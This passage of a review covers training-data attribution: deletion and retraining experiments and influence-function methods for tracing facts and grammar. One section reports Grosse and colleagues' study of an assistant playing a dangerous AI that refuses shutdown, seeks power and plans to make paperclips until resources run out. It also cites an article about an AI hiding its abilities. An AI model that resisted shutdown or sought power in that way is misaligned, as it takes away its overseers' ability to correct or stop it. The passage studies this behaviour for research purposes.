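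Edits to the training data can be much smaller than removing whole documents. In a test of gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues searched for documents that mention professions the model stereotyped, and swapped the gender of the stereotypical pronouns. This changed at most 0.7% of the tokens but made the model less likely to resolve pronouns according to the stereotype.

Nadkarni and colleagues find that adding or removing relevant documents consistently promotes or suppresses learning, but that adding them doesn't guarantee it and removing them doesn't always prevent it. This is enough to show that the documents are a cause under the paper's definition, which requires a cause to change the outcome but not to be the only cause or account for the whole outcome.

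### Deleting facts from one language

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, deleted facts from an entire stage of training. They further trained a 572-million-parameter model that had learned from English text on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in some English so it would forget less. They then repeated this with edited versions of the Persian text. They tested the models on about 500 facts in both languages, offering the right answer with four plausible wrong ones, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

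| Persian training text | Share of tokens removed | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in Persian on facts the model gets wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Without random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 30.1% |

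Training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy by about 21 points. Deleting the sentences that name both the subject and the answer removed only a third of this gain, while deleting every sentence that names the subject removed about two thirds.

Oji and colleagues suspect that the model picks up facts from across sentence boundaries. Suppose a page reads "Jacques-Louis David was a French painter. He was born in Paris." Neither sentence contains both names, so the first kind of deletion leaves the page unchanged. The second kind deletes the first sentence, so nothing shows who "he" is. The last column of the table supports this explanation. If the model gets a fact wrong in English, it probably didn't carry the fact over from English. Accuracy on such facts hardly fell when only the sentences with both names were missing, but the full deletion brought it back to the English model's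 level.

The full deletion also made the corpus 8.5% smaller, and a model might do worse because it has less Persian to learn from. To rule this out, Oji and colleagues deleted almost as much text at random from another copy of the corpus, but kept every sentence that names a tested subject or answer. The model trained on this copy did as well as the one trained on the complete corpus, so the amount of text doesn't explain the drop.

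The random deletion doesn't rule out every other explanation, because it leaves all the names in the text. After the full deletion, the subjects' names never appear in Persian script in the training data, so the model may fail to recognise the person in the question even if it has learned the fact in English. Oji and colleagues tried to test this by replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contain the name but no information about the fact. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. When they phrased the prompts as questions, however, the model trained with the neutral sentences scored about three points higher than the one trained after the full deletion. With only one trained model per version, differences of this size could be chance. A better test might delete the same number of sentences about each subject but choose ones that don't bear on the fact.

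Some knowledge survived even the full deletion, and part of it seems to have come from English. The model gave the right answer in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't. The English model, which had never been trained on Persian, showed almost no such gap (27.5% against 24.1%), which suggests that the facts known in English weren't simply easier. The success rate also depended on how often the subject occurred in the English training text. It was close to the untrained model's for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, and 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. A model trained on a multilingual corpus might therefore still learn about David from the French pages after every English page about him is deleted.

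Good guesses can also be mistaken for surviving knowledge. When Oji and colleagues replaced the plausible wrong answers with random ones, the score after the full deletion rose from 32.4% to 42.4%. If only one of five cities is in Iran, a model can guess the birthplace from a person's Iranian name. A removal experiment whose wrong answers are easy to rule out will overestimate how much knowledge survived.

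### What the search leaves behind

Researchers can only delete the text they find, and string search misses some of it because names vary. *LMEnt* gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that a page may also call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". *LMEnt* labels every mention in the English Wikipedia with the entity it refers to, using hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what words like "he" or "the team" stand for. In a test with 1,000 entities, searching by these labels found more correct passages than string search did for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of string search.

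Adding a list of known aliases to the search made the results worse. One listed alias for the city of Buffalo is "City of Light", which is better known as a nickname for Paris. When the researchers retrieved many passages per entity, only 27% of those found by a case-insensitive search with aliases referred to the right one. The figure was 84% for a case-sensitive search for the main name alone, and stayed above 97% for passages found through the labels. Using aliases to delete Buffalo from a corpus would therefore also delete many passages about Paris. Labelling avoids this but requires much more computation. Labelling Wikipedia's 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight H100 processors, so at the same speed Dolma 3 Mix would take more than 22 years.

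Even a perfect list of mentions would miss text that only implies the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues, who found that models recalled facts even when the search had found no text mentioning both entities. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to default answers and to transfer from related facts.

### When every document is dispensable

Redundancy makes these gaps in the search more serious. Suppose ten pages state David's birthplace. Without them, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10, because his name is French. Each page halves the remaining distance to 0.90, so the first raises the probability to 0.50. The numbers are invented, but such diminishing returns are plausible for a fact that a model can learn from a few good examples.

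| Pages deleted | Pages left | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.899 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.898 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.700 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.100 |

Deleting any one of the ten pages lowers the probability by 0.0008. Ten times that is 0.008, but deleting all ten lowers the probability by 0.80, a hundred times as much. So each page can correctly get a near-zero influence score even though the group has a very large effect. If search finds ten biographies that give David's birthplace, and an accurate influence method ranks none of them highly, the two results are consistent, and the biographies may still have been important as a group.

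*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that adding up the influence estimates for individual examples usually underestimated the group's effect in its experiments, which covered tasks such as spam classification. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, also notes that related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

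*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the opposite error. Two near-duplicates may each look highly influential, but adding both has about the same effect as adding one, so summing their influences overstates the effect. Either error is possible in the table, depending on the starting point. Adding the first page to a corpus with none raises the probability by 0.40. Crediting all ten pages with that amount gives a total of 4.0, which is impossible for a probability and five times the true effect. The paper adds an interaction term for each pair of examples, and its estimates tracked the results of retraining without whole groups much better than earlier influence methods did. Pairwise terms may not be enough for a fact that appears on hundreds of pages, because a page can be redundant even when no single other page replaces it.

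The table also shows that a removal experiment can fail even if the search misses only one or two pages. If it finds nine of the ten pages, the probability of "Paris" only falls to 0.50, so the model keeps half of what it gained from the pages. If it finds eight, the model keeps three quarters. The accuracy that remained after Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents containing both names could therefore mean either that the model learned the facts largely from other kinds of text or that it learned them from a few supporting documents the search missed.

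### What a checkpoint has already learned

When training resumes from a checkpoint, knowledge can also survive because the model has already trained on earlier documents about the same facts. It may have been so close to answering "Paris" before training on the edited data that a single weak hint was enough. Nadkarni and colleagues mention earlier documents as a possible reason for the partial effects, but their experiments can't separate this reason from the others.

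The method also can't show what the finished model would know. If a model doesn't get the pages about David between steps 1,500 and 2,000, it will probably get others later and learn his birthplace then. The experiments stopped at the end of the edited stretch, so they measured only whether a model had learned a fact by that point. They also covered only the beginning of training, when the models were learning most quickly. Facts learned this early are probably common ones, so the results may not apply to rare facts learned much later or never.

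The short runs can be repeated several times for each condition. The edited and unedited versions also start from the same parameters, so fewer accidental differences can build up between them. Only training from scratch shows what a model would be like if it had never seen the documents, but it leaves more room for chance differences, and few research groups can afford several runs. Oji and colleagues' design lies between the two. They removed the facts from the whole Persian stage, but they couldn't undo what the model had learned from English. To estimate how it would do without that knowledge, they had to use the 20% expected from guessing among five answers.

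A convincing test for David's birthplace would train a small model from scratch on a public corpus. The researchers would find the relevant pages by labelled mentions instead of strings, and replace deleted pages with other text of the same length. They would leave in the pages about comparable painters as controls, offer other French cities as wrong answers, and train every version several times. Deleting the pages in stages, for example a tenth, half, nine tenths and all of them, would also help. If the model still answers "Paris" until the last few pages are gone, the pages were redundant, and we should expect low scores for single pages. If accuracy falls steadily from the start, each page was contributing, and a good attribution method should give the pages clearly positive scores. If the model still answers "Paris" after every page is deleted, it either guessed or learned the answer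 from text that doesn't mention David.

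## Do influence methods recover sources that retraining has confirmed?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers either compared an attribution ranking with the documents that a search had found, or deleted documents and retrained the model. Sindlinger and colleagues combined the two approaches by testing whether influence methods give high ranks to the sentences whose deletion had apparently made a model fail a question.

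### Deleting a grammatical construction

The procedure has three steps:

1. Search the corpus for a property, such as a grammatical construction or the names of both entities in a fact, and set aside the sentences that have it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what is left. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
3. Score the training sentences for each of these questions with GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction), and count how many of the top ten have the property.

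Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and freely licensed texts. They tested grammar with minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would get 50% right. Most of the pairs came from *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. Its pairs were generated from templates written by linguists and checked against human judgments.

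The results below are for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last two columns show how many pairs only one of the two models got right.

| Construction | Correct / incorrect sentence | Full model | Filtered model | Only full model right | Only filtered model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars. / There are all cars. | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore. / I'm playing anymore. | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
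| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself. / The boy hurt herself. | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |

English allows "few" but not "all" after "there are". Negative polarity items are words, such as "anymore" and "ever", that are grammatical mainly in negative contexts. In the wh-island pairs, "which" has to stay next to its noun. A reflexive pronoun has to match the noun it refers to.

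Without the relevant sentences in its training data, the model scored near or below chance on every construction except existential "there". Sindlinger and colleagues think that their filter missed some of the "there" sentences and that the construction is easy to learn anyway.

The results depend heavily on the choice of test pairs. One of BLiMP's own pairs for negative polarity items contrasts "Many skateboards also roll" with "Many skateboards ever roll". The filtered model's training data doesn't contain the word "ever", so the model assigns the second sentence a low probability whether or not it has learned the rule. On BLiMP's pairs, the model trained on 130 million tokens scored 47.3% and its filtered counterpart 63.0%. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore used 100 pairs from a newer collection, which Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) introduce in *BLiMPPI*. The collection covers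 several negative polarity items and builds its pairs from real sentences.

The last column of the table shows how firmly retraining confirmed each source. Deleting the examples of a construction shouldn't help a model with that construction, so the pairs that only the filtered model gets right suggest how many answers change for other reasons. For example, the two models received their training sentences in different orders. If order alone flips about as many answers in each direction, roughly 100 of the 354 reflexive pairs may be unrelated to the deleted sentences. For existential "there", the same estimate is only one of 69.

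### The influence contrast

If we ask which training sentences influenced the probability of "The boy hurt himself", many will be about boys or injuries and have nothing to do with reflexives. To remove this effect, Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a sentence's influence on the incorrect member of the pair from its influence on the correct one:

influence contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

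The scores in this example are invented.

| Training sentence | Influence on "The boy hurt himself" | Influence on "The boy hurt herself" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt the dog. | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| The boy hurt his knee. | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| The old man taught himself to paint. | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The sentence about the dog ranks first by influence on the correct sentence alone, but last by the contrast, because it makes the correct and incorrect sentences more probable by almost the same amount. The sentence about the knee keeps a fairly high score. It has no reflexive, but it connects a boy with a masculine pronoun.

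Someone tracing an ordinary answer usually has no matching wrong answer to subtract, and doesn't always know whether the answer is right. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone. This made little difference for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but far fewer of the deleted sentences reached the top for reflexives and negative polarity items. For these two constructions, the results with subtraction are better than a user could expect in practice.

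### How often the deleted sentences came first

For precision@10, a sentence counts as correct here if it has the deleted property. These are the scores with the influence contrast:

| Construction | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

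K-FAC was the best method for all four constructions, though the figures for negative polarity items are based on only 33 pairs. BM25 did worse than K-FAC on "there" and negative polarity items and about as well on wh-islands, but it scored 100% on reflexives.

That perfect score is unsurprising because the filter for reflexives was itself a word search, which removed every sentence containing a word like "himself". The two test sentences differ only in this word, so BM25's contrast gives its highest scores to sentences that contain "himself", and all of these are correct by definition. For negative polarity items, the test sentences differ in "not" rather than "anymore", so BM25's contrast depends on the wrong word. The result for wh-islands is harder to explain. "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?" contain the same words, and BM25 ignores word order, so we would expect a contrast of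 zero for every training sentence.

The filters for the other two constructions relied on a program that analyses sentence structure. Sindlinger and colleagues checked each filter by hand on 100 candidate sentences. The wh-island filter found only 62% of the real examples, and only 62% of the sentences it found were real. An influence method that returned only real examples might score just 62% or so, because the examples the filter missed would be counted as wrong. K-FAC's 50% is not far below that. The filter for "there" was better. It found 78% of the real examples, and 93% of the sentences it found were real.

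The scores also depend on how we decide that a model has learned a pair. The tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens, while the other reflexives are single tokens. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the extra token puts "himself" at a disadvantage. When Sindlinger and colleagues corrected for length, the number of usable reflexive pairs fell from 354 to 222, and K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46%. For negative polarity items, the same correction left eight pairs and lowered K-FAC's precision to 27.5%. K-FAC still scored higher than the other two methods in every case.

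Most of the deleted sentences that K-FAC found contained the same key word as the query. In the largest model, this was true of 96% of the hits for reflexives and 79% for negative polarity items. A query with "anymore" sometimes led to a sentence with "ever", but a query with "himself" almost never led to one with "themselves". This could mean that the model learns each word separately, or that the gradients mostly reflect shared words.

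One comparison suggests that K-FAC's rankings reflect more than shared words. Sindlinger and colleagues also calculated its precision for pairs that didn't meet their test of having been learned from the deleted sentences. If K-FAC only matched wording, it should do equally well on these pairs and the learned ones. It did better on the learned pairs in nearly all settings, though the gap was small for reflexives and wh-islands. For three of the four constructions, the gap was widest when the test required the full model to show a clear preference and the filtered model to fail.

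### Facts

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts, each in three wordings. A fact counts as learned only if the model ranks the right answer first among 5 to 60 candidates in all three wordings. They kept the facts whose two entities occur together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus. Because so few qualified, they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, where 3,221 facts qualified.

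For every fact that the full model had learned, the researchers deleted the sentences naming both of the fact's entities. They also deleted sentences naming only one of them if that entity occurred in fewer than 30,000 sentences. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. The filtered Wikipedia model still knew 398 of the 659 facts that the full model had learned. That left 261 Wikipedia facts for the attribution test, along with 52 from Common Corpus.

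Even these may include many that changed for other reasons. The filtered Wikipedia model also got 158 facts right that the full model had missed, and the filtered Common Corpus model got 30. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to interference between questions. If the training text no longer mentions Warsaw, for example, "Warsaw" stops competing with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance differences between training runs could also contribute, and they would cause losses as well as gains. Training a second model on the full corpus would show how many facts change without any deletion, but each version was trained only once.

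No influence method had a precision@10 above 35% on Common Corpus or 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, slightly ahead of K-FAC. Across grammar and facts, precision tends to be lower where retraining gave weaker confirmation. Existential "there" has the highest precision, with 69 losses against one gain, while the facts have some of the lowest precision, with fewer than two losses for every gain. With only six cases, this could be a coincidence, but some of the low scores may come from questions that never depended on the deleted sentences.

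Sindlinger and colleagues then looked at the top ten sentences K-FAC had returned for the Wikipedia facts. Only 19% named both entities, while 66% named just one. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, such a sentence might mention Paris but not France. Others contained the relation with a different entity, such as "capital of" with Germany, or with no entity at all.

Many of the sentences that name only one entity may not be mistakes. The answer key requires both names, but the researchers had also deleted sentences with one name if the entity wasn't too common. Such a sentence could be part of the text whose removal made the model forget the fact and still count as a miss. The Persian deletion experiment by Oji and colleagues supports this, since accuracy fell much further once they also deleted the sentences naming only the subject.

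Some results do look like artefacts. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues explain that scaling every gradient to the same length gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

The candidate set probably also made the task easier than searching the whole corpus. Scoring every sentence would have taken too much computation, so the researchers drew five million sentences at random from the rest of the corpus and added all the deleted sentences for the fact in question. Because Common Corpus has 146 million training sentences and Wikipedia has 196 million, the supporting sentences were about 30 to 40 times as concentrated among the candidates as in the full corpus. For grammar, the sample kept the original proportions.

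### Direct and indirect evidence

When an influence method ranks "The boy hurt his knee" highly for a question about "himself", the ranking may be a mistake, or the model may have learned something about reflexives from that sentence. Linguists distinguish direct evidence, which contains the construction, from indirect evidence, which only lets a learner infer the rule.

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) tested how well models use each kind. They invented words, here written "wug", inserted sentences containing them into 16 million words of Wikipedia, and trained small models on the result. One test was whether the model prefers "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". The direct evidence was the correct test sentence. Less direct evidence kept the structure but changed the words ("wug is painting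 herself"), and the most indirect evidence changed the structure too ("wug judges her work").

The models learned from the direct sentences. But for some constructions, they failed to learn from sentences that differed only in their words, even with up to 100 exposures, and they rarely learned from sentences with a different structure.

Deleting direct evidence from natural text has given more optimistic results. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which models lost little accuracy on a range of BLiMP constructions when their training data lacked direct examples. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) likewise found no consistent benefit from direct examples, and in some cases models did better without them. A possible reason is that direct examples of question formation are complex sentences, so removing them leaves simpler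 text to learn from.

These findings may be compatible. Oba and colleagues' models had to work out the gender or number of a new word, while the models in the deletion experiments had to apply a rule to words they already knew from other sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest instead that leftover patterns of neighbouring words may keep a filtered model's accuracy somewhat above chance without any real generalisation.

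### Deleting what the influence function found

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for the indirect evidence itself. They studied 15 BLiMP constructions with five 67-million-parameter models, which were trained on the same 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences but started from different random parameters. For each construction, they ranked every training sentence with EK-FAC, set aside the direct examples, and selected the top 60,000 of the rest. They trained a new model without these 60,000 sentences, using the same starting parameters and keeping the other sentences in their original order.

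Their influence scores also use the contrast within a minimal pair. The margin is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and the loss is

loss = −log σ(margin), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The gradient of this loss weights each pair by σ(−margin). A pair with a margin of 3, which the model already gets clearly right, has a weight of 0.05, while a pair with a margin of zero has a weight of 0.5. The ranking therefore favors sentences that help with pairs the model gets wrong or barely gets right. Dai and colleagues average the loss over hundreds of pairs, which gives one ranking per construction instead of one per pair. They tested the retrained models on pairs they hadn't used for the ranking.

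The table gives average accuracy over the five models for some of the constructions. The random sentences match the indirect evidence in length and word frequency. The 60,000 BM25 sentences were selected by the words they share with the test pairs. Neither group contains direct examples.

| Correct / incorrect sentence | Full data | Without random sentences | Without BM25's sentences | Without indirect evidence |
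|---|---|---|---|---|
| There aren't many / all lights darkening. | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Craig explored that grocery store / stores. | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers. | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / herself. | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain. | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
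| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen. | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the indirect evidence hurt performance more than removing the random sentences for all 15 constructions in all five models. The additional drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. This is strong evidence that the influence function found sentences that matter, since the researchers trained 270 models to check it. Removing BM25's sentences usually had little effect, so shared words don't explain the result.

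The damage was also specific to each construction. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another construction's evidence lowered it by 0.3. If the influence function had picked sentences useful for learning English in general, the two figures would be much closer.

Many of the sentences have a structure similar to the construction's. For the pair about the actresses, one of the highly ranked sentences is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." For 11 constructions, Dai and colleagues could count how many structural features of direct evidence each sentence had. The indirect evidence had 1.3 to 62 times as many of these features as the random sentences, with a median of 4.7.

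But some of this evidence counts as "indirect" only because of how the filters work. The filter for agreement between a noun and "this" or "those" covers only the nouns that occur in BLiMP. The phrase "those products" therefore counts as indirect evidence because "products" isn't on the list, even though it is an ordinary example of the rule. Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand to see how many direct examples the filters missed.

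Some of the accuracies are also too low to be explained only by the model no longer knowing the rule. A model that couldn't tell "It's herself who Karen criticized" from the incorrect version might score around 50%, or somewhat less if the incorrect sentences used more probable word sequences. A model that scores 6.3% assigns the wrong sentence a higher probability almost every time. Dai and colleagues removed the sentences that most favoured the correct versions and kept those that favoured the incorrect ones, so they may have trained the model towards the wrong answer. They acknowledge that for constructions the models had barely learned, the removal may only have shifted preferences about BLiMP's templates. The damage tended to be greatest for these constructions.

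They also removed 60,000 direct examples for the five constructions that had enough of them, and this hurt performance less than removing the indirect evidence. This doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general, because the direct examples were chosen at random, while the indirect ones were the highest-ranked in the corpus. A fairer comparison would remove the most influential direct examples.

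### When is a miss an error?

Both studies tested reflexives on the same set of BLiMP pairs, but they define a hit differently. Sindlinger and colleagues count any sentence with a reflexive, so the one about ESPN's personalities would be a hit. Dai and colleagues also require a relative clause inside the subject, as in "actresses that thought about Alice", so they would count the same sentence as indirect evidence. For reflexives, only 1.4% of Dai and colleagues' 100 highest-ranked sentences were direct examples, compared with 90% for existential "there". We therefore need to know how narrowly a study defines a hit before we call a low score a failure of the method.

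Dai and colleagues' retraining shows that many sentences outside a narrow definition affect the model. Sindlinger and colleagues found similar sentences in K-FAC's results. For most constructions, most of the top sentences without the deleted property still contained something relevant, such as a negation without a polarity item. They didn't retrain without these sentences, though. Dai and colleagues' result also applies to 60,000 sentences as a group, which could contain many irrelevant ones. For two constructions, they repeated the test with only the top 20,000, and the extra loss was about 60% as large. The highest-ranked third therefore had a disproportionately large effect, but the test doesn't show whether any particular sentence in a top ten belongs there.

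Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining does not rule out indirect evidence for reflexives, even though the filtered model failed without the direct examples. They deleted every sentence with a word like "himself", so the filtered model had no chance to learn these words. The full model could have learned "himself" from the deleted sentences, and learned that boys go with masculine pronouns from sentences like the one about the knee. Removing either group might then make the model fail, in which case both should get a high influence score.

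Other results are clearly due to the methods. On wh-islands, K-FAC's precision was 50% and TrackStar's was 15%, for the same model and pairs. The real influence of each sentence doesn't depend on how we estimate it, so indirect evidence can't explain this gap. At least one of the rankings must be quite wrong, and TrackStar's is more likely to be wrong because K-FAC approximates the curvature more faithfully. The fragments with only a name and a date also point to a flaw in the scoring.

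A method can also correctly estimate influence on a different quantity from the one the researcher meant to trace. The loss on a whole sentence depends on its topic, its style and every word in it. *Concept Influence* reports that ordinary influence functions tend to pick out training examples with similar syntax, while influence on a concept inside the model picks out examples closer in meaning. The same problem appears with reflexives. The ranking changed between the plain score and the influence contrast, although both used the same model and training sentences and differed only in the quantity being traced.

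All of these models are small, and the balance between direct and indirect evidence may change with size. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, K-FAC returned fewer sentences with reflexives and more with related structures as the training data grew. This lowered its precision, but the method may not have got worse, since the larger models may have learned the rule from a wider range of sentences. Each version was trained only once, so it is hard to be sure that the trend is real.

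Nobody has yet tested the misses for facts as Dai and colleagues did for grammar. One could take a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", find the sentences that K-FAC ranks highest for it, and delete those that name only Paris or only France. After doing the same for many other facts, one would retrain the model. The control would be to delete equally many other sentences with the same names and of similar length, then retrain. If the model loses more facts after the first deletion than after the control, K-FAC has found something that a search for the names would miss.

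## Can the sources of reasoning and behaviour be checked in the same way?

A program can delete every sentence containing "himself" from a corpus by searching for the word, but no string identifies the texts from which an assistant learned to object to a shutdown, or from which a model learned to work out (7 − 4) × 7. Researchers who want to trace such behaviour first have to decide what counts as its source. They have tried documents that contain the answer, documents that explain the method, texts that strongly activate some part of the model, and Wikipedia edits by a known group. What their results prove depends on this choice, on whether the documents they ranked were in the model's training data, and on whether they retrained a model to check the ranking.

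### An assistant that refused a shutdown

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four Anthropic models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Some of their queries came from conversations in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant played a dangerous AI. In one, the user tells the assistant it will be shut down and asks for its consent. The assistant refuses and says it enjoys living and learning. The researchers looked for 512-token pretraining sequences that made this reply more probable.

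They couldn't score the whole corpus, so they chose candidates in two ways. Their word filter kept 10,000 sequences for each query, and they also scored a large unfiltered sample. To decide on the sample's size, they estimated how many random sequences they would need to find ten as influential as the word filter's top ten. For most queries the estimate was about five million, and they scored at least ten million. This was still a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some sequences with even more influence.

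| The assistant's reply | An influential text for the smallest model | An influential text for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to consent to a shutdown | A commentary on an Israeli coalition that has no right to "continue existing" | A novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay |
| Plans to make paperclips until resources run out | The word "paper", repeated hundreds of times | An article about an AI that might hide its abilities until it can protect itself |
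| Says its goal is to gain power and resources | Notes on a game server where players gather resources and fight hostile players | An essay on machines that would disable their own off switch |

For the smallest model, the influential texts mostly repeat a few words of the query, while for the largest model they share the query's theme. Other influential texts for the shutdown reply describe a man dying of thirst in a desert and a day in the life of someone with chronic illnesses, and neither is about an AI.

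Grosse and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the assistant was imitating stories and essays about such machines, though not copying their sentences. They consider it only weak evidence against the idea that the model was planning how to reach a goal, because an ability to plan might come from many texts, each with too little influence to stand out.

No single text had much influence on any of these replies. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence in the training data would multiply the probability of the completion by e, or about 2.7. None of the sequences plotted for the eight queries scored that high. The largest model's paperclip text in the table scored 0.075, an 8% increase in probability.

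The published examples also look more relevant than the full rankings, because Grosse and colleagues usually passed over sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. These sequences often seemed irrelevant. They marked a sequence as spurious if the square root of the sum of its squared token influences, divided by the sum of their absolute values, exceeded 2/3. For example, token influences of 9, 1 and 1 give √83 / 11 = 0.83. They don't know whether such sequences are errors of the method or real influences. Crowdworkers who knew nothing about the experiment found most of the top sequences for seven queries relevant, but a good search engine can also return relevant texts.

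Nobody retrained a model to test the role-play results, and outsiders can't search the corpus. The researchers also analysed pretrained models, but the replies came from a larger, fine-tuned model. At best, the influential texts explain how the assistant was able to give such a reply, not why it did.

### The same facts in the opposite order

Grosse and colleagues tested one pattern experimentally. They invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote training sentences about it. They measured how much each sentence would influence the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that mentioned the presidency before the name had high influence scores, even when reworded. When the name came first, the score fell sharply, and deleting the words about the presidency made no further difference, so only the name still had an effect.

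Translation gave a similar result. A text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing each pair lowered the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

A search for documents that contain both "Zorald Pfaff" and "Astrobia" returns the sentence with the names in either order, and both versions support the fact. An influence function would rank one version far above the other. That ranking may correctly reflect how the model learns, or it may miss some of what happens in training. Grosse and colleagues point out that their scores describe only small changes around the final parameters, so a model could still learn to connect the two orders over a whole training run.

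### Answers and procedures in mathematics

A reasoning question has an answer that researchers can search for in the pretraining data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used such searches to compare reasoning with factual recall. They gave 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations. The researchers chose reasoning tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate, and factual questions of which each model got half right.

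They scored five million sequences, about 2.5 billion tokens, sampled from across each model's pretraining. They then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-ranked sequences for each query. They searched for keywords such as "8848", the height of Mount Everest in metres, had a larger language model read the sequences, and manually checked the answers it found. For a reasoning query, the steps could be in separate documents, so "7 − 4 = 3" in one and "3 × 7 = 21" in another counted as an answer.

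| Queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

(The 7.4% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Ruis and colleagues say they found the answer to two reasoning queries, which would be 5% of 40.)

The answers to reasoning questions might have been missing from the sample, so the researchers searched a random part of it. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, they found answers to single steps in documents outside the top 500, and for one query they found the full answer. The model had therefore trained on many of these small sums, but the documents containing them didn't rank highly. For the slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps, though they expect their keywords missed others. The larger model's reasoning queries were all slopes and equations, so we can learn very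 little from its 0%, because we can't expect an influence function to rank an answer highly if the sample hardly contains any.

The factual figures have a similar problem. The range of 30% to 55% is a poor measure of how often influence functions miss a source, although Sindlinger and colleagues cite it as a sign that they often fail to find supporting text. One question was about the year the Beinecke Library opened, and if no page in the sample gives the year, no method could return one. Ruis and colleagues themselves attribute the larger model's lower figure to its more obscure questions. The models had also answered half of the questions wrongly, and there is no obvious reason why a page with the right answer would make a wrong one more probable. An exact search for the English wording would not have found the supporting pages that were in Spanish or Portuguese.

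### Do the models learn methods?

If the model did not get its solutions from documents that contain them, it must have learned to calculate in some other way. Ruis and colleagues argue that it learned procedures, such as the formula for a slope, and applied them to new numbers. They have several reasons for thinking so:

- A document that influences one slope query tends to influence the others. The scores of the five million documents correlate between queries of the same type in three of the four cases, whereas most factual queries show no such correlation.
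- Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope queries in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. In the larger model, the same eight documents account for all 51 appearances.
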